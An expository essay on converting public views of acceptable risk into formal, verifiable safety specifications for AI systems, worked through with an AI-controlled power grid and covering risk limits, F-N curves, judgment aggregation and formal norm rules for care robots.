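Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its limit by comparison, requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, a survey by the British consultancy DG Cities, found that only 3.7% of respondents would use a vehicle slightly less safe than such a driver, while 36.8% would use one that was equally safe and 56.5% one that was slightly safer. Acceptance rose about tenfold from "slightly less safe" to "equally safe", perhaps because people reacted to whether the vehicle met the benchmark and paid little attention to the amount of risk.

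Nobody has settled what accident rate the benchmark of careful and competent driving stands for. The UK Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Participants described careful and competent driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a speed that suits the road, and had little idea of real collision rates. When facilitators showed them road incidents, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the collision, a standard that would allow almost no collisions.

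The workshop researchers suggest that regulators may need to measure both behaviour and outcomes. A formal specification can cover both too. For the grid, "warn every household on the medical register an hour before a planned disconnection" is a rule about behaviour, and a verifier could check it without estimating the probability of death.

### Tolerated risk from advanced AI

Setting a limit that can be checked is harder when the possible harm is a global catastrophe. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. That standard could mean several different numbers. Noetel gives a risk of death of 1 in 30 million per flight and a total of about 150 deaths a year. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*,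 cite a US design rule that limits the probability of failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. A drafter would have to decide which number to use and what should replace a flight as the unit for AI systems.

Benefits seem to change the answer a lot. Noetel reports that half of the Australians would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If the other half would accept it, at least 44% of the sample both expected aviation-level safety and would take a far greater risk for a large enough reward. Their answers may still be consistent, because the first question mentioned no reward and they may have been thinking of ordinary products.

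On another question, about 80% of respondents said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. A drafter can't treat 0.5% as a limit the public accepts, because the question offered only two levels of risk and respondents might have preferred 0.05% and a longer wait.

By Noetel's headline figure, forecasters' estimates of AI risk are at least 4,000 times the risk of flying. He illustrates this with five Dreamliners crashing every day, which would kill about 550,000 people a year if each plane carried 300. But the comparison spreads a small chance of an enormous disaster evenly over the years, and people may reasonably feel that one disaster with a million deaths is worse than a million separate deaths.

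### Limits for small and large disasters

Safety engineers use F-N curves to set limits for accidents of different sizes. These are the societal risk curves that ARIA wanted researchers to adapt to AI. $F(N)$ is the yearly frequency of events with at least $N$ deaths, and a common form of limit is

$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^a}$$

The constant $C$ is the permitted frequency of events with at least one death. The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the permitted frequency falls as events get larger. The table shows the permitted frequencies for other sizes if events with ten or more deaths may occur once in 1,000 years.

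| Deaths | Permitted frequency if $a=1$ | Permitted frequency if $a=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | once in 100 years | once in 10 years |
| 10 or more | once in 1,000 years | once in 1,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 10 million years |

With an exponent of 1, an event ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. With an exponent of 2, it must be a hundred times as rare, which reflects a special aversion to large disasters. Dutch limits for hazardous industrial sites have used an exponent of 2, and British ones an exponent of 1.

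Here the higher exponent permits more deaths, although it looks more cautious. The average number of deaths a year is the sum of $F(1)$, $F(2)$, $F(3)$ and so on, because an event with three deaths counts once in each of the first three terms. A system operating exactly at the limit would cause about 16 deaths a century with an exponent of 2. With an exponent of 1, and no event above 10,000 deaths, it would cause about 10. Both curves pass through the same point at ten deaths, so the steeper one allows ten times as many events with one or more deaths. The effect of the exponent depends on the point that fixes the curve. If the two curves met at one death instead, the steeper one would be stricter for every larger event.

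*The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, a 1993 working paper by Linnerooth-Bayer, discusses whether officials overreact to rare, conspicuous disasters and do too little about cars, diet and smoking. Most people who die early don't die in a collective disaster, so effort spent preventing such disasters may save fewer lives. The case for a higher exponent is that a hundred deaths at once can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a village, while a hundred deaths in different places do not. A society can also recover from any number of small accidents but perhaps not from one very large one. The choice of exponent is a value judgement, so it is suitable for an assembly to make.

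Organisers can work out people's exponents without using the term. They could describe a 1 in 1,000 chance of a blackout that kills ten people, then ask how rare a blackout that kills a hundred would have to be for the two risks to seem equally bad. An answer of 1 in 10,000 implies an exponent of 1, 1 in 30,000 implies about 1.5, and 1 in 100,000 implies 2. Organisers should repeat the question with other death tolls, because a person's answers may not fit a single exponent.

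### From a yearly limit to a single decision

Suppose an assembly in the grid's region accepts the row of the table on which both curves agree. Under this limit, blackouts with ten or more deaths may happen at most once in 1,000 years, counting only those the former control room would have prevented. This gives a yearly risk budget of 0.001. The limit would apply alongside the limit for individual households.

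Ten AI controllers now run the grid, one in each district, and each makes a decision every five minutes. A verifier checks decisions, so the drafter has to divide the budget. The tool for this is the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

$$P(H_1 \text{ or } H_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } H_n) \le P(H_1) + P(H_2) + \dots + P(H_n)$$

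The calculation has three steps:

1. Ten controllers share the budget equally, so each may have a yearly risk of $0.001/10 = 0.0001$.
2. Each controller makes $12 \times 24 \times 365 = 105{,}120$ decisions a year.
3. Each decision may therefore carry a risk of $0.0001/105{,}120 \approx 9.5 \times 10^{-10}$, or about 9.5 in 10 billion.

The finished requirement limits the probability that each decision leads to such a blackout to at most 9.5 in 10 billion. The world model calculates this probability given everything that has happened up to that decision. The blackout may come hours after the decision, so the model has to predict events hours ahead.

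The union bound holds however the failures depend on each other, but it can overstate the total risk. One wrong weather forecast might spoil twelve decisions in a row and cause a single blackout, and the bound would count that risk twelve times. A controller that is safe enough might then fail the check. The check can also miss risks. If each proof assumes that the neighbouring controllers behave normally, a blackout that spreads between districts may fall outside all ten proofs. The drafter has to verify the ten controllers together or make each proof cover the worst that the neighbours could do.

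### Choices that participants never made

The assembly chose one number and one event, and the drafter made the other choices. Some of the drafter's choices affect the result far more than the arithmetic does. Each row of the table below the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Yearly limit per controller | Limit per decision |
|---|---|---|
| As calculated above | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 in 10 billion |
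| The budget covers 100 regions that use the same software | 1 in a million | 9.5 in a trillion |
| The budget covers a service life of 30 years | 1 in 300,000 | 32 in a trillion |
| Shares follow population, and the controller serves half the region | 1 in 2,000 | 48 in 10 billion |

If each of the 100 regions had its own budget, the country could expect a deadly blackout about once every ten years. An assembly that met in one region may not have thought about the other 99. Similarly, a yearly risk of 0.001 adds up to about 3% over 30 years, which some members might find much harder to accept than "once in 1,000 years".

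Equal shares treat residents of different districts unequally. Suppose one district has 10,000 people, another has 500,000, and a blackout kills exactly ten people in the district where it happens. If both controllers use their full yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, each resident of the small district has a 1 in 10 million chance of dying in a blackout that year, and each resident of the large one has a chance 50 times lower. Shares in proportion to population would make these chances equal, but would also make it much harder for the small district's controller to pass.

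The drafter can also divide the budget unequally over time. If 1% of decisions fall during storms and receive half of the controller's budget, each storm decision may be about 50 times as risky as in the original calculation, and the limit for every other decision roughly halves. The yearly total stays the same, and the controller has more leeway during storms, when it needs it, but people in the districts that storms hit most often might object.

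The limit also depends on which population it covers. "Ten or more deaths" could count only residents, or also visitors and people in a neighbouring region whose power the controller imports during a shortage. This choice is easy to miss because it changes the event but not the number.

A drafter could put most of these choices to an assembly as plain questions, such as "Should a small town get the same protection per person as the city?" The division between storms and calm weather is more technical, but the assembly could still forbid a result it finds unfair.

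### How much testing would be enough

Suppose that engineers wanted to confirm the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year by watching the controllers run. If a controller's true yearly risk were exactly $p$, the chance of $n$ years without a failure would be $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than $p$, they need this chance to be at most 5%:

$$(1-0.0001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 30{,}000$$

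The ten controllers would have to run for 3,000 years without a deadly blackout. One failure would raise the requirement from 30,000 system-years to about 47,000. A major software update could make the earlier years worthless as evidence, since they would come from a different controller. Shariff and colleagues describe the same problem for self-driving cars, which would need to drive billions of miles to prove their safety. The cars can only cover that distance if they are widely used, but people want the proof before they use them.

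A simulator can run through 30,000 years in an afternoon, but it is a world model, so the guarantee depends on that model. Small probabilities are very sensitive to gaps in it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has missed some way for a deadly blackout to start, and that, if it has, such a blackout has a 10% chance of happening each year. This adds 0.001 to the yearly risk, ten times the controller's limit, and no proof within the model would reveal it.

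Nuclear regulators reduce the problem by also setting limits for events that come before the harm. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that US reactor operators must show a risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. France has a stricter limit for core damage, 1 in 100,000. Core damage is more common than a large release, so its rate is easier to estimate from the records.

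The grid could have a similar limit for near misses, such as a district losing all its reserve power. If one near miss in a hundred leads to a deadly blackout, the limit would be one near miss per controller every 100 years. Confirming that rate takes about 300 system-years, which is 30 years with ten controllers or three years with a hundred. Engineers would get real evidence within a reasonable time, but the one-in-a-hundred figure would still be an estimate from the model.

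### Harms that are not deaths

An F-N curve can only be drawn for harms that can be counted, and many of the harms people fear from AI have no obvious unit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most AI-specific risk management standards predate general-purpose systems and were meant for narrow ones. A general-purpose system can do many more kinds of damage than a narrow system such as a grid controller.

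*Affirmative safety* shows what numerical limits for such harms might look like. Its examples, which are only illustrations, include:

- 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power without adequate precautions;
- 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation;
- 1 in 10,000 for a widespread, significant increase in discrimination;
- 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons.

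The list doesn't specify a time period. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an unprecedented concentration of power would add up to almost 10% over a century if it applied each year, but would stay at 0.1% if it covered all time. The events are also vaguely defined, since people disagree about what counts as an "unprecedented" concentration of power at least as much as about how likely one is.

Some of these harms do have a usable unit. A limit on an economic shock can use lost income or jobs, and a curve for money works the same way as one for deaths. Discrimination is usually a pattern across many decisions, so a limit on the difference between groups fits it better than a limit on the probability of one event. For example, a grid controller that always disconnected the same poor district could satisfy every limit on deaths. The specification could require that, over a year, no district loses more than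 twice the average hours of power per household. Participants would have to say whether twice the average is fair, but a verifier could check whether the controller meets that limit.

For other harms, a ban may be more suitable than a numerical limit. The rule "The controller must not use residents' political views when it chooses a district" can be checked if the designers keep such data out of the system. Koessler and colleagues point out that numerical risk limits tend to reflect an ethics of overall welfare, but that regulators can build other principles into them. For instance, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals or prisons.

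A single limit can cover all harms only if they are converted into one unit, such as money. Koessler and colleagues see a real advantage in common units, which help companies spend their safety money consistently across different risks. But somebody has to decide, for example, how many hours without heating are as bad as one death. If the public hasn't discussed that question, setting separate limits is more honest. A harm with no workable definition should appear on a published list of things the proof doesn't cover.

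### Whether a number gives false precision

The limit of 9.5 in 10 billion looks like a measurement because it is so precise, but it comes from a round number that the assembly might just as well have set at 0.0005 or 0.003. The survey of Chinese road users shows that one set of answers can support limits that differ by a factor of ninety. Critics of numerical limits object that such a figure implies knowledge that nobody has.

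Koessler and colleagues consider AI risks extremely hard to estimate, and they warn that a limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend using risk limits to inform decisions about advanced AI but not to determine them. For now, they think the limits are mainly useful for helping to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards.

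The reply to critics of expert estimates also applies to limits, because refusing to state a number only leaves it implicit. If a grid operator decides against a second power line to a village and nobody writes down the chance of a blackout there, the villagers can't compare their risk with the city's. Koessler and colleagues add that setting a limit in advance guards against motivated reasoning, in which a company sees an inconvenient result and decides the risk was acceptable all along.

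This is a good argument for stating a limit, but not for treating the number as precise. A drafter can find out how much the imprecision matters by running the verifier at the stated limit and at limits ten times stricter and ten times looser. If the controller passes all three checks, the exact number makes no practical difference. If it passes only the loosest, the assembly should learn this, and what a safer controller would cost, before anyone treats its number as final.

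Two limits can also work better than one. Koessler and colleagues cite British nuclear guidance under which a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, a common approach is to require operators to reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A range this wide suits rough answers from the public. A verifier can check the upper limit directly, but to check the middle range it would need a figure for "grossly disproportionate", such as ten times the value of the harm avoided, and a value for that harm.

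## Combining conflicting answers into one specification

The calculations for the grid assumed that the assembly had settled on one limit. If its members still disagree after days of discussion, organisers need an aggregation rule, which combines many people's answers into one. Majority voting on each clause, the obvious choice, can produce a contradiction even when every voter is consistent.

### Majority votes that contradict each other

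Suppose the grid controller disconnected a substation for repairs, and a district lost power for five hours. Three residents have to decide whether the specification should forbid such an action. They have already agreed on a rule: forbid the action if and only if the outage is a serious harm and was foreseeable. They vote as follows:

| | Serious harm? | Foreseeable? | Forbid the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
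| Resident A | yes | yes | yes |
| Resident B | yes | no | no |
| Resident C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each resident has applied the rule correctly, but the group concludes, by two votes to one each time, that the outage was a serious harm, that it was foreseeable, and that the specification should not forbid the action. Together, these conclusions contradict the agreed rule. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a verifier that took the rule and the three conclusions as premises could "prove" any controller safe.

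Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, and also judge whether both are true. No aggregation rule for such a group can do all of the following:

- accept every combination of answers, as long as each person's own answers are consistent and complete;
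- give everyone equal weight;
- decide each question only from the answers to that question, and in the same way for every question;
- always produce collective answers that are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.

A majority vote meets every condition except the last. Giving up equal weight hardly helps. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) reviews later proofs that the only remaining rules either let one fixed person decide everything or always choose the opposite of what that person thinks. Majority voting is safe when the clauses have no logical connection. It can fail when a specification deals with three or more statements that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one of them were dropped.

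### Ways out and their costs

The residents could vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results. "Serious" and "foreseeable" each win, so the specification forbids the action. This method suits a specification well, because a decision that five hours without power is serious also applies to outages that nobody has discussed. But it rewards insincere voting, since Resident C, who opposes the ban, can block it by pretending that the outage was unforeseeable.

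Voting on premises can even impose something that every voter rejects. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Each premise still passes by two votes to one, so the workers have to give up the pay rise.

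Voting only on the conclusion avoids that result. The three residents would allow the action, but the group would have no view on what counts as serious or foreseeable, so a drafter could not apply its decision to the next outage.

Organisers can also require more than a simple majority. If the largest set of conflicting statements has $k$ members, a threshold above $(k-1)/k$ rules out contradictions. For the residents, $k$ is 3, so a statement needs more than two thirds of the votes. With three voters, all three must agree, and none of the questions gets an answer. In a specification where ten clauses can conflict, the threshold would be above 90%. According to List, the drawback of this approach is stalemate, and somebody would have to decide what the controller may do where the specification has gaps.

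A compromise rule picks the consistent set of answers with the fewest total differences from everyone's answers. For the residents, it produces a three-way tie, because each resident's set differs from the other two by a total of four answers, while a set of three noes differs from the residents' sets by a total of five. Larger groups will tie less often, but someone still has to choose how to break ties and whether every clause should count equally.

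More discussion sometimes removes the problem. Suppose the members of an assembly can be lined up, perhaps from most to least cautious, so that on every question all the yes votes are on one side. If the number of members is odd, the majority's answers then match those of the person in the middle, who is consistent. But no order of the three residents works, and organisers can't guarantee that an assembly will ever line up this way.

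Finally, the group can appoint someone to resolve contradictions. A drafter may easily end up doing this without being appointed, by tidying up the text.

List also reports that, in general, a rule is proof against insincere answers only if the result on each question depends on the answers to that question alone. Premise voting and the compromise rule both give up this protection. For specifications, premise voting still seems the best starting point, because a verifier needs the definitions. Organisers should then show participants the conclusions that follow, so that a ban everyone opposes doesn't go unnoticed.

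### Which options society should consent to

An assembly can judge whole options, such as ten complete plans for sharing out power during a shortage, instead of voting on clauses. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (September 2026), Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues ask which options on a list society should consent to. The paper came out of Markus Brill's ARIA-funded project on aggregating safety preferences.

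Each person scores all the options and marks those they find acceptable. The rule then returns the options that have society's consent, which may be all of them or none, and somebody else later chooses among them. A specification is similar, since it sets limits and leaves the system to choose within them. Dong and colleagues' examples include operators of autonomous energy grids, who decide what a system may do without human approval.

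They give three grounds for excluding an option:

- too few people approve of it;
- it comes at a disproportionate expense to a minority;
- a clearly better option exists.

An approval threshold deals with the first. An option passes if at least a share $\alpha$ of the people, for example half, approve of it. Dong and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of rule that judges each option independently of the others, treats people and options equally, and never rejects an option because it gained approval.

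A threshold takes no account of who disapproves, though. If 30% of people reject a plan, they may be scattered individuals with mild and unrelated objections, or they may all live in the district that the plan would disconnect first. The Disapproval Veto Core (DVC) distinguishes these cases by letting united groups block options. Let $n$ be the number of people, $S$ a group of them, and $B_S(c)$ the share of all options that everyone in the group prefers to option $c$. The group blocks $c$ if none of its members approves of $c$ and

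$$B_S(c) > 1-\frac{|S|}{n}$$

Suppose there are ten options, and 30% of the people rank them identically and approve of none. This group can block an option if it prefers more than 70% of the list to that option. It prefers nine options to its lowest-ranked one and eight to the next lowest, so it can block both, whatever everyone else wants. It can't block the third lowest, because it prefers only seven options to that one, which is exactly 70%.

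The DVC has an obvious gap. It can let through an option that hardly anyone approves of, if the people who reject it don't agree on enough better ones. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core (AWVC) closes this gap by comparing the size of the group with the number of people who approve of the option, $s_c$, instead of with the whole population. The members of the group must again all disapprove of $c$, and the condition becomes

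$$B_S(c) > 1-\frac{|S|}{s_c}$$

An option that nobody approves of fails automatically. If more people disapprove of an option than approve of it, the fraction is above 1 and the disapprovers can always block it, so at least half of the people approve of every surviving option. Small minorities gain little from the change, since a united 5% can block just over 5% of the options if everyone else approves of them, compared with 5% under the DVC. Larger minorities gain much more. The 30% in the example could now block their bottom four options even if everyone else approves of them, because 30/70 is about 0.43.

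Both vetoes depend on the list of options, which gives whoever writes the list some control over what the minority can block. Suppose a drafter adds ten absurd plans that everyone ranks below the original ten. Under the DVC, the 30% can now block five of the 20 options, but all five are absurd ones, so the two plans they used to block survive. The AWVC has the same weakness. Organisers would need a rule for who may add options, and perhaps a first round to remove those without any support.

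For the third ground, Dong and colleagues compare options in pairs. A person counts in favour of option $c$ against option $d$ if they approve only of $c$, or if they disapprove of both but prefer $c$. An option survives if a chain of wins or ties leads from it to every other option. If one or more options have everyone's approval, only those options survive. Applying this test to the options that pass the AWVC gives a rule that covers all three grounds.

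### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tried their rules on existing and simulated data:

- 319 prompts from CoVal, OpenAI's collection of contested prompts, each with four AI responses that people had ranked and could flag as unacceptable;
- 600 simulated elections;
- nine surveys from real political elections;
- 60 cases based on 301 people's priorities for giving kidneys to patients, each with 100 hypothetical recipients as the options;
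- 60 cases based on the moral preferences of 137 people from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, each with 100 policies as the options.

The DVC protected minorities but also accepted unpopular options. On 52 of the CoVal prompts, and in every political, kidney and Moral Machine case, it accepted at least one option that fewer than half of voters approved. In the median political survey, only 4% of voters approved the least popular option it accepted.

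A majority threshold had the opposite fault. On 50 CoVal prompts and in 37 kidney cases, it accepted something that a united minority could have blocked under the DVC. The AWVC avoided both faults in all five datasets, as its definition guarantees. But on most of the 175 CoVal prompts where at least one response had unanimous approval, the AWVC also accepted a response that someone rejected. Adding the pairwise test solved this, though in the kidney cases it left little more than one option.

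The theorems already established which rules could fail, so the useful finding is that these failures are common. The data are weaker evidence of whether people would accept the outcomes. In the kidney and Moral Machine cases, the researchers calculated approvals from people's preferences instead of asking them what was acceptable. Flagging was optional in CoVal, so some responses may count as approved only because participants skipped flagging, and some participants flagged a response that they had ranked above one they accepted. Dong and colleagues also assume that everyone answers truthfully.

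### Mixtures that everyone accepts

Sometimes no single option is acceptable to everyone, but a lottery that gives each option a probability is. For instance, a company might send 90% of requests to a powerful but riskier AI model and 10% to a more robust one. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) study how to find such a lottery in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, which ARIA also supported.

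In their model, each person has a private score for every option and a private minimum. They accept a mixture if its average score, weighted by the probabilities, reaches that minimum. The organisers never see the scores and can only ask "Would you accept this mixture?" Choo and colleagues give this example with three people and three options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Minimum | Score of the mixture |
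|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| Person 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Person 2 rejects option 1, person 3 rejects option 2, and person 1 rejects option 3. The mixture gives the options probabilities of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. For person 1, the average is

$$0.25\times1.0+0.60\times0.6+0.15\times0.2=0.64$$

This is above the minimum of 0.6, and the same calculation works for the other two. Option 2 gets most of the probability because only person 3 objects to it. A small chance of option 3 satisfies person 3 but leaves person 1 worse off, and the chance of option 1 makes up for that.

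The simplest of their methods for finding such a mixture works like this:

1. The software proposes a mixture that fits every person's limit it has learned so far.
2. It asks the other people, one by one, whether they accept.
3. When someone refuses, it learns that person's limit. It asks about each option alone, then about mixtures of an option they accept and one they reject, each time halving the range in which their answer changes.
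4. It repeats these steps until everyone accepts, or until no mixture fits the limits it has learned.

With $n$ people, $m$ options and scores in steps of $\varepsilon$, learning one person's limit takes on the order of $m\log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions. With three options and steps of 0.1, that is roughly 17 questions. The whole search takes at most on the order of $n^2+nm\log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions. When there are far more people than options, a version that picks people at random needs to learn only a small share of the limits. But Choo and colleagues prove that any reliable method needs a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to the number of people, because anyone left unasked might have refused.

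If the search fails, it ends with a certificate that no mixture of the listed options meets everyone's minimum. The organisers should then stop looking for a compromise among those options and design better ones, for example by adding a safeguard. The certificate can be short because, with $m$ options, there is always a group of at most $m$ people whose limits already conflict. With three options, an auditor needs to check no more than three people.

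Such a certificate is useful to an assembly because it shows exactly whose demands are incompatible. It could also put those few people under heavy pressure to give way. One person who refuses everything, sincerely or not, is enough to produce a certificate. Unanimity therefore seems better suited to a few bodies that must each sign off on a system, such as a regulator, a hospital trust and a grid operator, than to a platform with 1,000 users. An alternative is to look for the mixture that the most people accept, but Choo and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

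### Whether it is fair to randomise

Choo and colleagues treat lotteries only as a way to satisfy more people's limits, and leave aside whether lotteries are fair. This omission matters when the options put different people at risk. Suppose that in a shortage the grid controller must disconnect either the north or the south of the region, which have equal populations. If it always chooses the north, each northern household has a 3 in 10,000 chance of serious harm in a year and southern households have none. Always choosing the south reverses this. If the limit is 2 in 10,000 per household, neither plan passes. If the controller tosses a coin each time, every household's risk is 1.5 in 10,000, so the plan passes.

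Flipping the coin leaves the expected number of people harmed unchanged, but everyone shares the danger. That seems fair if the two halves of the region have equally strong claims to electricity, but not if most of the ventilator users live in the north, because both halves get the same odds even though the north has more to lose.

The case for a lottery is also weaker if the controller draws only once. Person 3 in the example above accepts the mixture but rejects options 1 and 2 on their own, and the lottery picks one of these 85% of the time. A single, permanent draw will therefore probably leave this person with an option they find unacceptable, while thousands of separate draws will give them something close to the average they agreed to. This makes a mixture much easier to defend for frequent, small decisions than for one that could kill people or can't be undone.

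When a decision recurs, taking turns is often even better than tossing a coin. If there are ten shortages in a year and a coin toss decides each one, there is a 1 in 512 chance that the same half of the region loses power all ten times. Under a rota, each half loses power five times. The rota may need adjusting if some shortages are much longer than others. It is also predictable, which helps people prepare but might help burglars too.

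### Letting people's models vote

Few people could rank every action a grid controller might take. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried a different approach with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit whose volunteers drive donated food to the groups that need it. Someone had to decide which group should get each donation, weighing need against the volunteer's driving distance. Over a year, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a computer model of how they thought the choice should be made.

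For each new donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives each recipient a point for every recipient ranked below it and adds up the points. The staff member who makes the decision then sees the system's recommendation with an explanation.

Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and they considered the combined system fair. In a test on past donations, it distributed food more equally than the human dispatchers had and was no less efficient. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the managers had been deciding. This is encouraging evidence that people without technical training can express their values in a form a computer can use, at least in a small organisation they know well. But Lee and colleagues also found that the way people built their models may have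 influenced the beliefs recorded in them.

The Borda rule often favours compromises. Suppose that, out of ten plans, 70% of people rank plan X first and plan Y second, while the other 30% rank Y first and X last. X scores an average of 6.3 points and Y scores 8.3, so Y wins although most people prefer X. But if the majority falsely rank Y last, its score drops to 2.7 and X wins. When a model votes on someone's behalf, that person could build this exaggeration into the model, where it would affect every decision.

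### How averaging treats minorities

Another way to combine people's models is to average them, as earlier researchers proposed for the Moral Machine data. They represented each person's preferences as a list of weights, such as how much it matters that a victim is a child or is crossing legally, and averaged each weight across people.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how a minority fares under this method. Their model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same preferences. They examined how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. Under a proportional rule, a 30% minority would win 30% of these disputes.

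Averaging gives a minority less than its proportional share of influence, even if everyone is honest, and the shortfall grows as its views diverge from the majority's. If the two groups agree on half of all choices, the model implies that a 30% minority wins about 26% of the disputes. If they agree on only one choice in six, it wins about 13%.

Dishonesty makes this far worse, because the majority can exaggerate its own weights so that the average matches what it really wants, whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever both sides reach a stable point, where neither gains by changing its answers. No stable point exists if the groups are close to complete opposites and similar in size. Real groups are more varied than this, and most members of the public would not know how to exaggerate effectively, but organised campaigns might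 well work it out.

Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight removes the reward for exaggeration in their model, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The other alternative is to pick one person at random and use that person's weights for everyone. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of deciding. But this ignores everyone else's answers, and economists have objected that it leaves too much to chance for momentous decisions, which surely include specifying rules for a power grid. A 30% chance of setting all the rules is also a poor substitute for the reliable veto that the DVC and AWVC provide over the worst ones.

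### What each rule assumes, and who should choose it

Every one of these rules needs a certain kind of answer, and its result means little if people's answers are not of that kind.

| Aggregation rule | What people provide | What the rule assumes about the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each clause | yes or no | an answer to one clause has no logical consequences for another |
| Vote on premises | yes or no to each premise | people judge each premise without regard to the conclusion |
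| Approval threshold | the options they accept | "acceptable" is about equally demanding for everyone |
| DVC and AWVC | a ranking and the options they accept | people can compare every option, and the list is balanced |
| Unanimous mixture | acceptance or refusal of mixtures | people care about the average outcome, and a refusal isn't a bargaining move |
| Borda rule | a ranking | each step down a ranking matters equally |
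| Average of weights | weights, or choices that reveal them | people's weights are on a common scale and not exaggerated |

Organisers can check some of these assumptions by asking the same question twice in different words, or by seeing whether people who accept a 10% chance of an option also accept a 9% chance. Sincerity is harder to check, so a rule that rewards lying is safer with a randomly chosen assembly than on an open platform, because the assembly's members have little time to coordinate.

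The choice of rule also involves values, because there is no true answer to how much power a 30% minority should have. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the weight given to each group of stakeholders should be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers, because technical arguments could otherwise override the public's input.

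This leads to a regress, since the council needs a rule for choosing the rule. Whoever commissions the process has to end the regress somewhere, and a sensible way is to have the council hold a simple vote on a few candidate rules. The members could compare the rules without following the proofs. They could look at invented cases, such as one involving the north and south of the region, see which plans each rule would allow, and say which results they find fair.

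As with pooling experts' estimates, the council should choose its rule before anyone sees the real answers. Organisers can then run the same answers through the other rules, where the data allow it, and publish the differences. If all the rules allow the same plans, the choice hardly mattered. The three residents would learn that their ban depends entirely on whether they vote on the premises or on the conclusion, and they could discuss the outage again before a drafter writes either result into the specification.

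## Writing the rules in a formal language and checking them for conflicts

The three residents' rule about outages already has an if-then form that suits a computer: if the outage is a serious harm and was foreseeable, forbid the action. Researchers have developed ways to write such rules most fully for robots that care for people, using a method called SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). Unlike the plain-language rules for chat models, SLEEC rules are exact enough for software to search them for contradictions and to check a robot's design against them.

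### From a principle to something a robot can sense

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, divide the work into five stages:

1. **Capabilities:** the team lists what the robot can sense and do.
2. **Elicitation:** ethicists, lawyers, engineers, users and others turn general principles into rules.
3. **Well-formedness checks:** software looks for contradictions and gaps in the rules.
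4. **Implementation:** engineers build the rules into the robot's training and controls.
5. **Verification:** software checks whether the robot's design obeys the rules.

A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If they can't solve it, they cancel the robot, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good outcome.

One example is ALMI, a prototype robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define its two tasks, which are to help cook a simple pasta dish and to call for help after a fall or fire.

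The team starts with capabilities because a rule can refer only to things the robot can sense or do. Some of these are events, such as a smoke alarm or a call to the emergency services. Others are measures, such as whether the user is busy, which the robot can read at any time.

In the elicitation stage, the team looks for a more concrete proxy for each principle. For human autonomy, the proxy is assent. The team then links assent to a measure called "humanAssents", which the robot determines using speech recognition.

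Each step loses some of the principle. Autonomy includes understanding a choice and being free to change one's mind. Assent is a "yes" on one occasion, and the measure is a trained system's guess about whether the person said it. The rule that uses this measure is exact, but the vagueness is now in the speech recogniser, as at level 4 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale.

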